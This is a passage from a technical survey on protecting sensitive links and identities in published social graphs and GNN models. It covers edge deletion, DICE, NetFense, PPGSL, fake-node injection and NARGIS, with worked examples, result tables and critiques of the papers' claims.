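These results also show how much an AUC depends on which pairs a test compares. When Bingham compared the true owner with another owner who had a similar number of links, a classifier scored 0.577. When he drew the false candidates from people already connected to the company, the score rose to 0.989, because the classifier had only learned to pick whoever had no connection to the company.

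In the six-person graph, deleting BE along with BC, AB and BD would give B this kind of protection, but it would also remove all information about B's friendships from the graph.

### Target privacy preserving

*Target Privacy Preserving for Social Networks* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives owners a way to choose which surrounding edges to delete. The owner first deletes the sensitive links, called targets, and then deletes up to $k$ more links to make the targets harder to predict. The paper assumes that the attacker has the whole released graph and looks for small patterns that a missing link would complete.

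They consider three patterns. A target would complete a triangle if a path of two steps joins its ends, and a rectangle if a path of three steps does. It would complete the third pattern, RecTri, if there is a path of each length and the two paths share one intermediate node. Each copy of the chosen pattern that a target would complete counts as one piece of support for it. BC, for example, has three supporting triangles, through A, D and E.

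Let $s(P,t)$ be the number of copies that still support target $t$ after the owner deletes the set of edges $P$. The aim is to choose at most $k$ edges that maximise

$$f(P) = C - \sum_{t} s(P,t)$$

where $C$ is a constant large enough to keep the result from going below zero. In other words, the owner tries to break as many supporting copies as possible. Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly on every large graph. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm. It counts how many surviving copies each edge belongs to, deletes the edge with the highest count, and repeats until it has used up the budget or broken every copy.

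A greedy choice can be a poor one in many problems, but here deletions have diminishing returns. If $A$ is a subset of $B$, and $p$ is an edge in neither, then

$$f(A \cup \{p\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{p\}) - f(B)$$

This holds because each copy can break only once. Deleting AC breaks the triangle through A unless AB is already gone. A deletion also never creates a new copy, so $f$ never falls.

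These two properties guarantee that the greedy algorithm breaks at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the copies that the best set of $k$ edges would break. Suppose the best set would break $M$ copies, and the algorithm has broken $g$ so far. Deleting the whole best set now would break at least $M-g$ more copies, so at least one of its edges must break $(M-g)/k$ or more by itself. The algorithm picks an edge that does at least as well, which shrinks the shortfall $M-g$ to at most $1-1/k$ of its previous size. After $k$ steps the shortfall is at most $M(1-1/k)^k$, which is less than $M/e$.

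Some links may matter more than others, so the owner can also give each target its own deletion budget. The guarantee then drops to 50% if the algorithm considers all targets at every step, and to about 47% if it finishes one target before starting the next. In an example with five targets and two deletions, the version with a shared budget broke five triangles, and the two versions with separate budgets broke four and three.

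The proof depends on counting patterns, so it fails for Jaccard, Adamic–Adar and resource allocation. A deletion can raise those scores, as deleting EF did for BC. But once a target link has no supporting triangles, its endpoints have no common neighbours and all these scores are zero. Adding edges cannot achieve this, because a new edge cannot break an existing pattern.

Protection against one pattern does not guarantee protection against others. Two people with no common neighbours may still have many three-step paths between them. Jiang and colleagues leave attacks that count paths of every length to future work. In tests of a learned defence, Wu, Yang and colleagues found that deleting edges alone could not protect as well as both deleting and adding them.

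The same problem arises when people want to hide links from anyone watching the network. *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks* (2018) considers gang members who want to conceal their ties from the police, and examines which deletions most reduce a weighted sum of similarity scores. *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms* (Waniek, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents two simple rules that ordinary users can follow to hide their relationships on existing social media without the platform's help.

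### The cost, and who bears it

Jiang and colleagues tested their method on a university email network with 1,133 users and 5,451 links. They picked targets at random and deleted edges until no supporting copies remained. They measured utility loss as the average percentage change in six statistics, including path length, clustering and how clearly the graph divides into communities. The table gives the results for the greedy algorithm with a shared budget.

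| Targets | Deleting only the targets | Breaking all triangles | Breaking all rectangles | Breaking all RecTri copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64% | 1.95% | 2.49% | 1.23% |
| 50 | 1.14% | 2.97% | 7.98% | 3.14% |

Rectangles take the most deletions to break because there are so many of them. The 20 targets had 48 supporting triangles and 532 supporting rectangles. Breaking all the triangles took at most 48 deletions, less than 1% of the network's links.

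On a graph of 317,080 co-authors, the reported loss was below 0.02%, but this is weak evidence of the loss that full protection would cause. It was measured on only two statistics, after only 25 deletions for about 50 targets, which left more than 500 supporting triangles in place.

These losses all fall close to the targets, because only edges that belong to a supporting copy are worth deleting. Jiang and colleagues consider only these edges, which speeds up their algorithm about twentyfold on the email network. To break a triangle, the owner must cut a link between one end of the target and a common neighbour. Two people who have a hidden link and 30 friends in common must therefore lose at least 30 other links in total. People with a sensitive link inside a close-knit group lose the most, followed by friends who connect several hidden pairs.

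The owner can partly choose how the lost friendships are divided between B and C. Deleting BC, AB and BD removes three of B's four friends but only one of C's. Deleting BC, AB and CD instead leaves each with two friends and still reduces their common neighbours to one, though BC then ties with four other pairs instead of five. The greedy algorithm counts only broken copies, so it does not favour the more even split.

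Such losses are unlikely to show up in a GNN's overall accuracy. When D'Angelo and colleagues deleted half of the training edges and retrained a GCN, its accuracy fell from 79.7% to 75.2% on a graph of computer products, from 91.0% to 88.1% on a graph of photography products, and from 82.5% to 82.3% on a citation graph. The nodes' own features were often enough to classify them. Another type of GNN, which does not average over neighbours, was less stable. Its accuracy on the computer products fell from 42.7% to 25.0% when 20% of the edges were deleted. Even when average accuracy barely changes, nodes in sparse areas can be badly affected, because they have few other paths to make up for a missing edge.

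## Choosing which edges to add and delete by optimisation

A graph's owner can delete edges to make a hidden link look less likely and add edges to make other pairs look more likely. If the owner of the six-person graph deletes BC and AB, B and C still have two common neighbours, and only one other unlinked pair, D and E, has as many. Adding the false link DF gives D and E three common neighbours, while B and C have two, as do the pairs BF and CF. An attacker who ranks pairs by common neighbours would now suspect D and E first. Using deletion alone, the owner had to delete a third edge to put BC in a six-way tie, which left five edges. Combining deletion and addition leaves seven edges, six of them real, but it leads the attacker to suspect a link between two people who are not friends.

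Finding good combinations by hand soon becomes impossible. Call it a flip when the owner deletes an edge or adds a missing one. There are 455 ways to flip three of the 15 pairs in the six-person graph, and about $8 \times 10^{18}$ ways in the citation graph Cora, which has 2,708 nodes. Defenders therefore either follow a simple rule or treat the choice as an optimisation problem. If $G$ is the original graph, $G'$ the changed one and $S$ the set of sensitive links, the problem is

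$$\max_{G'} \;\; \text{error}\bigl(M_{G'},\, S\bigr) \;-\; \alpha \cdot \text{distance}(G, G')$$

where $M_{G'}$ is an attack model trained on the changed graph, and $\alpha$ sets the price of distortion. The difficulty is that the attacker learns from whatever the owner publishes, so every change to the graph can also change the attack.

### Cutting links inside a group and adding links outside it

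In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) proposed a simple rule for hiding a group of people from software that looks for communities. They named it DICE, for "disconnect internally, connect externally". With a budget of $b$ changes, the group deletes $d$ links between its own members and uses the other $b-d$ changes to link members to outsiders.

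The rule works against modularity, a score that many community-detection programs try to maximise. Modularity is high when groups have more internal edges than their members' degrees would produce by chance:

$$Q = \sum_{c} \left[ \frac{m_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

$m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $m_c$ the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ the sum of its members' degrees. In the six-person graph, the division into ABCD and EF has a modularity of 0.125. If A, B, C and D delete the edge BC and add the edge AF, that division scores only 0.055 and the division into AF and BCDE scores the same, so a program cannot use modularity to identify the true group.

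Choosing the best changes would require knowing which community-detection program the observer uses, so Waniek and colleagues designed a rule that doesn't depend on the program. In their tests, group members chose at random which links to cut and which outsiders to befriend. The tests covered seven detection programs, three terrorist networks, fragments of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and several kinds of artificial network. Each test started with a group that the program had identified exactly. Waniek and colleagues then measured how widely the program scattered the members across communities and how many outsiders it placed with them.

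DICE worked to varying degrees, and least well against Infomap, which finds groups where a random walk tends to linger and does not use modularity. The balance between deletions and additions made little difference, so the members can choose it themselves. Deleting links means losing real contacts, while adding links requires outsiders to accept them.

Waniek and colleagues also gave a rule for a leader who wants to look less central. The leader cuts the link to their best-connected contact and links that contact to several of the leader's least-connected contacts, so the leader can still reach the lost contact through them. With four changes per round, leaders kept or increased their influence in four of six simulated cases.

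DICE does not protect the group's usefulness to its members in this way. It may also leave a particular sensitive link in place, since it picks links at random. Later methods choose their changes more carefully. Tekin (2024), in *Knowledge Hiding on Graph Data*, sorts them by whether they hide one node, one community or every community in the graph. The method in *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search* (2023) hides one person from one community, but it does not account for the effect on everyone else. Journalists could use it to avoid a hostile government, but criminals could also use it to avoid police analysis.

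### Confusing one prediction while keeping another

*NetFense* (Hsieh and Li, 2021) protects a private attribute, such as gender, rather than a link. It changes edges so that a GNN predicts that attribute less accurately but can still predict a useful label, such as the person's interests.

NetFense is designed to make a model assign equal probability to both values of a two-valued private label. Making the model wrong as often as possible would be a mistake, because an attacker who knew it was wrong 98% of the time could reverse its predictions and be right 98% of the time.

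Its first step is to rule out flips that would disturb the graph too much, as measured by personalised PageRank. Imagine a walker who starts at one node, follows edges at random, and jumps back to the start with probability $\alpha = 0.1$ at each step. The share of time the walker spends at each node describes the starting node's surroundings. For all starting nodes together, these shares are

$$\Pi = \alpha \bigl( I - (1-\alpha) D^{-1} A \bigr)^{-1}$$

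where $A$ is the adjacency matrix, $D$ holds the degrees on its diagonal, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A shortcut from matrix algebra estimates how much each flip would change $\Pi$ without inverting the matrix again. The measure favours adding edges between nodes that are already close, and deleting edges between nodes that few walks connect.

On PIT, a graph of relations between terrorists, flipping pairs in order of this measure left the average clustering coefficient almost unchanged, while random flips reduced it sharply. In the main experiments, however, the filter excluded only the most disruptive tenth of pairs, so most of the flips it allowed were not among the least disruptive.

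NetFense then chooses among the remaining pairs. It trains two GCNs on the original graph, one for the private label and one for the useful label, and drops their non-linear functions so that it can quickly calculate the effect of any flip. To protect a node, it tries each allowed flip involving that node and keeps the one with the lowest loss:

$$L = \frac{(s_1 - s_2)^2}{s_{\text{useful}}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the node's scores for the two private values, and $s_{\text{useful}}$ is its score for the useful label that the model originally predicted. NetFense repeats this until it uses up its budget or has no pairs left to try.

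The square gives privacy priority. Suppose one flip brings the private scores to 0.55 and 0.45 but lowers the useful score to 0.5, giving a loss of 0.02. Another leaves the private scores at 0.6 and 0.4 and the useful score at 0.9, giving a loss of 0.044. NetFense would choose the first, despite the damage to the useful prediction. An owner who wants a different balance can change the exponents.

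Hsieh and Li tested NetFense on PIT and two citation graphs. These datasets have no official private label, so they used one of the nodes' binary features as the private label. In the citation graphs, this feature is whether a paper contains a certain word. They protected 40 nodes with up to 20 flips each, and compared NetFense with random flips and with Nettack, an attack used only to make the private prediction wrong. The table shows accuracy on the useful label, followed by accuracy on the private one.

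| Graph | Original | Random flips | Nettack | NetFense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 98.0% / 84.0% | 81.0% / 77.0% | 24.5% / 27.0% | 84.5% / 68.5% |
| Cora | 96.0% / 68.5% | 85.5% / 60.5% | 69.0% / 2.0% | 91.5% / 54.0% |
| PIT | 100% / 82.5% | 95.0% / 85.0% | 74.5% / 15.5% | 95.5% / 63.5% |

Aiming for wrong answers can still expose the private label. Nettack reduced the attacker's accuracy to 2% on Cora, so reversing the predictions would reveal the label 98% of the time. NetFense came close to the ideal of 50% on Cora, but on the other two graphs an attacker would still be right almost two times in three. NetFense preserved the useful label better than random flips on all three graphs, though only slightly on PIT.

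Twenty flips is also a large budget for one node. The average paper in Cora has four links, so using the full budget on a typical node would add many more false links than it had real ones. This may hardly affect the graph as a whole, but it would give that node a very different set of neighbours.

On Citeseer, changing the nodes' features instead of edges left the useful prediction as confident as before but did not make the private prediction any less confident. Hsieh and Li explain that flipping a feature changes one entry in one node's data, while flipping an edge changes which nodes contribute to a GCN's prediction and how much weight each receives. In later tests on Cora and PIT, changing both edges and features gave slightly better results than changing edges alone, but they still recommend changing only edges because users fill in their own profiles and a platform can't reasonably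 rewrite them.

A platform can't order people to make or end friendships either. Hsieh and Li suggest it could warn users when a new connection would expose a private attribute, or offer to hide the most revealing connections.

On PIT, the method protected the nodes with the fewest links much less than the others, lowering confidence in the private prediction by 0.17, against 0.49 to 0.58 for the other three groups. Protection also weakened when Hsieh and Li built a useful label that was closely related to the private one, since the same edges help to predict both. An attacker using a GNN designed to resist tampered graphs did no better than one using an ordinary GCN.

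### Training the graph against an attacker

NetFense trains its classifiers once, on the original graph, although a real attacker would train on the changed one. PPGSL, the learned defence by Wu, Yang and colleagues, keeps training new attackers as the graph changes. It protects sensitive links that the owner has already removed but that an attacker could infer, since their endpoints usually remain close together. The method has five steps:

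1. The owner replaces the 0s and 1s of the adjacency matrix with adjustable weights between 0 and 1.
2. The owner trains a surrogate attacker on this weighted graph. A two-layer GCN turns each node into a list of 64 numbers, and the similarity of two lists gives the probability $p$ of a link. The surrogate learns from visible edges and unlinked pairs, as a real attacker would, and never sees the sensitive links during training.
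3. The owner runs the surrogate on the sensitive links and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect its predictions. All the weights then move slightly in the direction that best hides the links for the least distortion.
4. The owner discards the surrogate, trains a new one from scratch on the adjusted graph, and returns to step 3.
5. After 500 adjustments, the owner turns the weights back into edges at random. A pair with a weight of 0.8 has an 80% chance of getting an edge.

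The adjustments in step 3 aim to reduce

$$L = \underset{(i,j) \in S}{\text{average}} \bigl[ -\ln(1 - p_{ij}) \bigr] \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i,j} \bigl( A_{ij} - A'_{ij} \bigr)^2$$

where $A$ is the original adjacency matrix and $A'$ the weighted one. The first term is large when the surrogate is confident that the sensitive links exist, and the second grows as the graph moves away from the original. If BC were the only sensitive link, lowering its probability from 0.9 to 0.5 would reduce the first term by 1.61. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a complete flip adds 0.02 to the second term, because each pair appears twice in the matrix. A smaller $\alpha$ allows more changes and gives more protection.

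The owner trains each surrogate from scratch because the first one learns from a graph that is close to the original. If the owner kept training it, it could retain patterns that a real attacker would never see, and the owner would then be defending against an unrealistic attacker. Wu and colleagues found that their method gave better privacy and utility than the usual approach of training both sides continuously.

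The full method is slow on large graphs, so a faster version trains a new surrogate only after every 50 adjustments and gives weights only to the existing edges and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs. It took 9.2 minutes to process a graph of 100,000 nodes on a desktop computer. Limiting the pairs also improved the results, because the unrestricted version added too many edges. The same kind of training can adjust the links of fake nodes instead of those between real ones.

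The first term of the loss rewards pushing $p$ all the way to zero, but a hidden pair that looks much less likely to be linked than an ordinary unlinked pair could also stand out. NetFense avoids this weakness. With this loss, the owner has to choose $\alpha$ so that the hidden pairs blend in, which means an AUC near 0.5 rather than as low as possible.

### Results on six graphs

Wu and colleagues tested PPGSL on three social networks (political blogs, LastFM users in Asia and Deezer users in Europe) and three citation graphs (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed). The graphs had between 1,490 and 28,281 nodes. In each graph, they hid 10% of the links and measured how well an attacker could distinguish them from the same number of unlinked pairs. For utility, they measured how well a model trained on the changed graph could classify nodes and predict a separate set of held-back ordinary links.

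On Cora, PPGSL reduced the AUC of most attacks to about 0.5, while the AUC for predicting ordinary links was 0.81 and the F1 score for classifying papers was 73%. An honest user and an attacker can thus apply similar methods to the same graph and get very different results, because the owner knows which pairs are sensitive and adjusts the graph around them. PPGSL therefore does not protect links that nobody has marked as sensitive.

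PPGSL usually gave more privacy for the same utility than the seven other defences in the comparison, which included random flips, a version of DICE and three methods based on differential privacy. Most of the seven never reduced the attacker's performance to 0.5, however much they changed the graph.

Combining edge additions and deletions gave the best trade-off on all six graphs when utility was measured by link prediction, but deletion alone was more often best when it was measured by node classification. Wu and colleagues suggest that false edges do more harm to classification, probably because they mix the features of unrelated nodes. The Deezer graph provides little evidence of this harm, since a model that ignored its edges could already classify users with an F1 score of 63%.

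### Attackers that the defender did not train against

Wu and colleagues claim that PPGSL protects sensitive links whatever model the attacker uses. They support this with tests against eight attacks, a test with mismatched surrogates and a proof.

The eight attacks are the most convincing evidence. Three count common neighbours in different ways, and a fourth, SEAL, trains a model on the small subgraph around each pair. None of these four closely resembles the surrogate. The other four turn each node into a list of numbers and compare the lists or train a classifier on them. One of them, which combines a GCN with cosine similarity, is almost the same as the surrogate. Wu and colleagues used this attack for their comparison of PPGSL with the other defences, so the comparison probably favours PPGSL.

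In the mismatch test, the defender and the attacker used different formulas to turn two nodes' numbers into a probability. Protection on Cora was only slightly worse than when the formulas matched. Both sides still used a GNN to produce the numbers, so the result shows little about attackers who don't use one.

The proof uses Fano's inequality, a general result about guessing from incomplete information:

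$$P(\text{error}) \ge \frac{H(S) - I(G';S) - 1}{\log_2 N}$$

$H(S)$ is the attacker's initial uncertainty about the sensitive links in bits, $I(G';S)$ is how much of that uncertainty the published graph removes, and $N$ is the number of possible sets of sensitive links. The inequality holds for every attacker, but an "error" means failing to identify the whole set exactly. For example, if each of 100 pairs is equally likely to have a hidden link or not, an attacker who learned the truth about 90 and guessed the other ten would still make an error 99.9% of the time.

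The proof also has to show that training reduces $I(G';S)$, and this part has a gap. If $Z'$ stands for the numbers that the surrogate computes for the nodes, the information in the published graph splits into two parts:

$$I(G';S) = I(Z';S) + I(G';S \mid Z')$$

Training reduces the first part, which is the information that the surrogate can use. The second part is the information in the graph that the surrogate cannot use, and the proof does not rule out an increase in it. The proof also assumes that the surrogate is fully retrained at every adjustment, but the experiments retrained it only once every 50 adjustments.

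The evidence therefore supports protection against attackers who judge pairs of nodes by their similarity or immediate surroundings. It does not cover attackers who first look for signs of the owner's changes, which none of the eight attacks did. It also does not cover attackers who already know some of the sensitive links, as in the knowledge-graph tests by Bouguerra and colleagues. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a GNN surrogate may not represent every attacker, and that a low average risk can hide a high risk for some people.

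### Flipping the least important pairs

An owner can also choose flips without simulating an attacker. In *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) select the flips that should harm utility least and rely on the resulting noise to confuse attackers.

Their defence is for models that generate new graphs, such as candidate drug molecules. A graph diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise that has been added to real graphs. It can then turn pure noise into new graphs that resemble the real ones. These generated graphs can reveal the training data. Wang and colleagues recovered up to 36% of a model's training graphs exactly by matching similar generated graphs and keeping the edges they shared. They could also tell whether a particular graph had been in the training data by giving it to the model, generating 100 new graphs,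 and measuring how closely these resembled the input or each other.

To find the least important pairs, the owner trains a GCN to classify the nodes of a graph, using their degrees as labels if they have no others. The importance of the pair $(i,j)$ is

$$\left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} \right|$$

which is how strongly the classification error $L$ responds to a small change in that entry of the adjacency matrix. The owner flips the pair with the lowest value, whether or not it has an edge, then recalculates and repeats. The budget is a fraction $r$ of the graph's edges. (Other defenders use gradients for the opposite purpose, to find flips that prevent a model from learning.)

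The owner can apply the flips to the training graphs before training the model, or to the generated graphs before releasing them. The second option requires no retraining, but it protects only the released graphs, because anyone who obtains the model can generate graphs without the flips.

Wang and colleagues report the defence's results for one model, EDP-GNN, and one dataset of 1,000 social networks averaging 20 nodes and 97 edges. Without a defence, their two membership attacks had AUCs of 0.979 and 0.995. Flipping pairs in the generated graphs with $r = 0.1$, or about nine flips per graph, reduced these to around 0.6 and 0.53. They measured utility by training a graph classifier on the generated graphs. When the defences were strong enough to bring the attacks below 0.6, the classifier's AUC fell by less than 0.05.

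This was a better trade-off than training the model with differential privacy or flipping pairs at random achieved. However, the random method's mildest setting flipped each pair with probability 0.1, or about 19 flips in a graph of average size. That is twice as many as the targeted defence needed, so the comparison does not show how well nine random flips would have worked. Membership attacks of this kind depend on close resemblance between graphs, and a few flips anywhere might be enough to disrupt them.

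## Injecting nodes

Edge insertion records a false connection between two real people. A data owner can avoid this by adding fake nodes and making sure every new edge has at least one fake end. This changes real people's degrees and neighbourhoods but leaves the edges between real people unchanged.

Suppose the owner of the six-person graph adds a fake person G and joins G to E. The degrees of B, C, E, A, D, F and G become 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so adding one node and one edge makes the graph 2-degree anonymous. However, F shares degree 1 only with G, so an attacker who recognises G as fake can identify F.

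Also joining G to F solves this. The degrees become 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and every real person shares a degree with at least two other real people. Injecting G takes two false edges to reach $k=3$ in this graph, whereas edge insertion took four.

The drawback is that nobody can deny a visible link between two real people. B, C and E now have degree 4, and all three are friends with one another. An attacker who knows that B and C had four friends each, and that the owner only added links, can be certain that B and C are friends. Someone who matches the graph against a second network also benefits, because every real link is still there.

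### Using as few fake nodes as possible

In *Why Waldo Befriended the Dummy*, Chester, Kapron and colleagues give an algorithm that reaches k-degree anonymity with close to the fewest fake nodes possible. They require the real nodes to be anonymous among themselves, and the real and fake nodes to be anonymous together. Joining G only to E fails the first requirement.

Like Liu and Terzi, they sort the degrees and cut the list into groups of at least $k$, but they minimise a different cost. A person can link to each fake node only once, so someone who must gain five links needs five fake nodes. The same five can serve everyone else too. The number of fake nodes therefore depends on the largest gap between the highest and lowest degree in any group. Let $M(i)$ be the smallest value this gap can take for the first $i$ nodes. With fewer than $2k$ nodes, $M(i) = d(1) - d(i)$. For longer lists,

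$$M(i) = \min_{k \le t \le i-k} \max\bigl\{\, M(t),\; d(t+1) - d(i) \,\bigr\}$$

where $t$ is again the position of the last cut.

The algorithm then assigns links to the fake nodes in rotation. It puts the fake nodes in a row and links the first person who needs, say, three links to the first three fake nodes. The next person's links start at the fourth, and the algorithm returns to the beginning of the row when it reaches the end. The fake nodes' degrees therefore differ by at most one. If those degrees match existing groups of real people, as G's degree of 2 does, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it uses at least $k$ fake nodes and links them to one another until they form a group of their own.

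Chester and colleagues proved that the result exceeds the minimum by at most $k$ nodes. When the largest gap is at least $k$, which is likely in social networks with a few very popular members, the result exceeds the minimum by at most one node.

An owner who has to protect only some of the nodes needs even fewer fake nodes. In one collection of Enron emails, only 151 of more than 65,000 addresses belonged to employees. Hiding the employees among themselves takes exactly as many fake nodes as the largest gap, because the fake nodes can pass for outsiders. Finding the smallest number of fake nodes becomes NP-hard for $k \ge 3$ if each node has a label and the attacker knows how many neighbours of each label a target has.

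### Counts and averages

Chester and colleagues measured the damage on a graph of 1,222 political blogs and 16,714 links, and compared it with published results for Liu and Terzi's edge insertion on the same graph. In the table, clustering is the share of two-step paths that belong to a triangle, and path length is a harmonic mean. Subgraph centrality counts the walks that start and end at the same node, giving short ones the most weight.

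| Measure | Original | $k=5$: fake nodes / false edges | $k=10$: fake nodes / false edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.226 | 0.205 / 0.221 | 0.183 / 0.221 |
| Path length | 2.51 | 2.48 / 2.48 | 2.43 / 2.46 |
| Subgraph centrality ($\times 10^{29}$) | 1.21 | 2.88 / 3.40 | 8.25 / 4.04 |

Chester and colleagues conclude that adding fake nodes preserves structure about as well as adding false edges. This is true of path length, but at $k=10$ the fake nodes reduced clustering by 0.043 and the false edges by only 0.005. A fake node probably adds many two-step paths and few triangles, because its neighbours often have no links to one another.

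Fake nodes also distort averages because software counts them as people. Joining G to E and F gives the six-person graph a seventh member, raising its average degree from 2.67 to 2.86 and its average distance from 1.60 to 1.71. No two real people are further apart than before, so the increase in distance comes entirely from G, who is three steps from A and D. The same effect probably explains why the average path length rose when Chester and colleagues anonymised a small graph of football teams.

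An owner could publish the number of fake nodes and the number of edges they have, which would let honest users recover the true average degree. To correct the clustering or path lengths, users would need to know which nodes are fake.

Any pattern among the real nodes survives, which suits researchers who want to know whether a pattern exists. They may find false examples but will not miss true ones. Chester and colleagues also claim that the number of cliques (groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else) with more than three members stays the same, but this is not true in general. A fake node joined to B, C and E would form a new clique of four with them.

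### Copying every node

Some graphs become useless if even a few real edges change. *Improving Privacy in Graphs Through Node Addition* (Takbiri, Shao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a map of the internet in which each node is a network run by one institution. Researchers use such maps to study the routes data can take. Deleting an edge may cut a network off, and a false edge between two real networks shows a route that doesn't exist.

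A fake network also creates a path between its neighbours. But networks have policies about which routes they announce, and the owner can give the fake network a policy that rules out any route through it. Friendship graphs have no such policies, so if the owner joined G to A and F, the distance between A and F would fall from three steps to two.

Takbiri and colleagues consider an attacker who has the original graph and has already located some of its members in the released one. Their defence, k-fold replication, adds $k-1$ copies of each node and links every copy of a node to every copy of its neighbours. Even if the attacker has located everyone except one person, that person could still be any of $k$ identical nodes. Publishing $k$ separate copies of the graph would not stop this attacker, who could identify the real copy from a single known node.

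This takes $(k-1)n$ fake nodes and $(k^2-1)|E|$ fake edges, where $|E|$ is the number of real edges. For the six-person graph with $k=2$, that is six fake nodes and 24 fake edges. With $k=10$, any graph would have nine fake nodes per real node and 99 fake edges per real edge.

Replication hides which copy of B is real, but it does not hide that B and C are friends. All copies of a person have exactly the same neighbours, so an attacker who knows $k$ can merge them and recover the structure of the original graph.

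*Reidentification and k-anonymity* (2011) recommends using copies more sparingly, to fill up groups of similar nodes that are too small. It warns that nodes protected this way face a higher risk of re-identification than nodes protected by a real anonymisation method. A group of five with four copies contains only one real person.

Takbiri and colleagues also propose a cheaper method against attackers who know only degrees. The owner picks a target degree $a$ above the highest degree in the graph and adds

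$$m = n - \frac{2|E|}{a}$$

fake nodes. The owner then links each real node $v$ to each fake node with probability $(a-d_v)/m$, which gives every node an expected degree of $a$. In a sparse graph this saves little compared with making one copy of each node. Take 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 10 and a highest degree just below 100. With $a=100$, the owner must add 900 fake nodes and about 90,000 fake edges to a graph that had 5,000 edges. On the six-person graph the method doesn't work at all, because the formula gives some probabilities above 1 for every possible $a$.

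Takbiri and colleagues derived their costs as formulas and did not test either method on real graphs.

### Opening extra accounts

Users can inject nodes without the platform's help. *Evading Overlapping Community Detection via Proxy Node Injection* (Loi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who wants to stop community-detection software from placing them in a particular group. In the simplest version, the user opens a few proxy accounts, befriends all of them, and links each pair of proxies with probability 1/2.

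This works well against programs that put everyone in exactly one community, because the proxies can draw the person into a different group. In tests with three such programs, it did about as well as, and sometimes better than, an earlier method that trained a model to choose which of the person's links to change. The exception was a map of the American power grid.

The trick fails against programs that allow communities to overlap. Such a program can place the person in a new group with the proxies while also keeping the person in the old one. Loi and colleagues therefore train a model by trial and error to make further changes within a fixed budget. It can link the proxies to other users and, unlike the trick, add or delete the person's own links to real people. They report that it outperforms existing methods.

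### Fake nodes with learned features

An owner who releases only a model can add fake nodes to the graph that the model uses. *How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy* (Mostafiz, Karim and Bertino, 2025) presents a defence called NARGIS based on this idea. NARGIS mainly defends against the attack by He and colleagues that infers links from similar class probabilities.

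Suppose a model gives three papers probabilities of 70%, 90% and 60% of belonging to the same class, and only the first and third are linked. Those two also have the closest probabilities, so the attacker correctly guesses that they are linked. If fake nodes shift the probabilities to 87%, 65% and 55%, all three papers keep their predicted class, but the second and third now have the closest probabilities, so the attacker wrongly guesses that they are linked.

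The owner places the fake nodes using spectral clustering, which splits a graph into groups with few links between them, based on the eigenvectors of a matrix built from its edges. The owner then joins one fake node to the centre of each group, which is the node with the lowest average distance to the others. Mostafiz and colleagues argue that the number of fake nodes should be inversely proportional to the graph's density. They used 10 for Cora, 20 for Citeseer and 60 for PubMed. This rule determines the ratios between these numbers but not the numbers themselves, such as the 10 for Cora.

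The fake nodes start with blank features, which the owner adjusts over ten rounds:

1. The owner trains the GNN to classify the real papers, with the fake nodes in the graph.
2. In the first round only, the owner trains a surrogate attacker to recognise linked pairs from the GNN's class probabilities.
3. The owner holds the GNN and the surrogate fixed and adjusts the fake nodes' features to reduce a defence loss.

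The defence loss has four parts:

$$L = 4L_{\text{miss}} + 0.8L_{\text{align}} + 2L_{\text{dist}} + 0.6L_{\text{corr}}$$

$L_{\text{miss}}$ falls when the surrogate misses real links. $L_{\text{dist}}$ and $L_{\text{corr}}$ measure similarity in two different ways, and both fall when the class probabilities of linked nodes become less similar. $L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the probability of each paper's correct class high, so the model stays useful.

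The GNNs in these tests have two layers, so a fake node directly affects only its group's centre and the centre's neighbours. The ten fake nodes on Cora probably reach a small part of its 2,708 papers this way. Any wider effect must come through the GNN's weights, which the owner retrains in each round with the fake nodes in place.

### How NARGIS compares with random noise

Mostafiz and colleagues tested NARGIS against eight versions of the link-stealing attack, one for each combination of three kinds of outside knowledge: the nodes' attributes, some of the true edges, and a separate graph to train on. They also tested it against the influence attack LinkTeller. They compared it with EdgeRand and LapGraph, two defences that add random noise to the adjacency matrix to provide edge differential privacy.

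On Cora with GraphSAGE, a GNN that treats a node's own features separately from its neighbours', NARGIS raised accuracy from 78.7% to 81.0%. But it reduced the AUC of the simplest attack, which uses no outside knowledge, only from 0.92 to 0.86. EdgeRand reduced the AUC to 0.81 with $\varepsilon=6$, and LapGraph reduced it to 0.69 with $\varepsilon=0.1$, although LapGraph also cut accuracy to 41.7%. NARGIS's gain in accuracy may be due to chance, since each figure is an average of three runs with the same random seed.

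The next table gives accuracy and the AUC of the same attack on the other two graphs. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Graph and model | No defence | EdgeRand, $\varepsilon=6$ | LapGraph, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | NARGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, GraphSAGE | 68.7% / 0.93 | 50.0% / 0.80 | 54.7% / 0.76 | 58.4% / 0.75 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 76.7% / 0.86 | 70.5% / 0.75 | 70.0% / 0.75 | 73.4% / 0.82 |
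| PubMed, GAT | 76.9% / 0.85 | 41.3% / 0.51 | 40.8% / 0.52 | 65.7% / 0.80 |

NARGIS beat both other defences on accuracy and privacy on Citeseer. On PubMed it kept more accuracy but gave less protection, so it is unclear from the table alone which defence offers the better trade-off.

The comparison is fairer when NARGIS is tuned for more privacy, which the owner can do by changing the weight on $L_{\text{align}}$. On PubMed with a GCN, tuned NARGIS had an accuracy of 54.5% and an AUC of 0.57, while LapGraph with $\varepsilon=6$ had 45.8% and 0.56. This supports the claim by Mostafiz and colleagues that NARGIS can preserve more accuracy for similar protection. However, they chose the weight using results against the same attack, and the best value ranged from 0.001 to 2 depending on the graph and the model.

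### Where NARGIS fails

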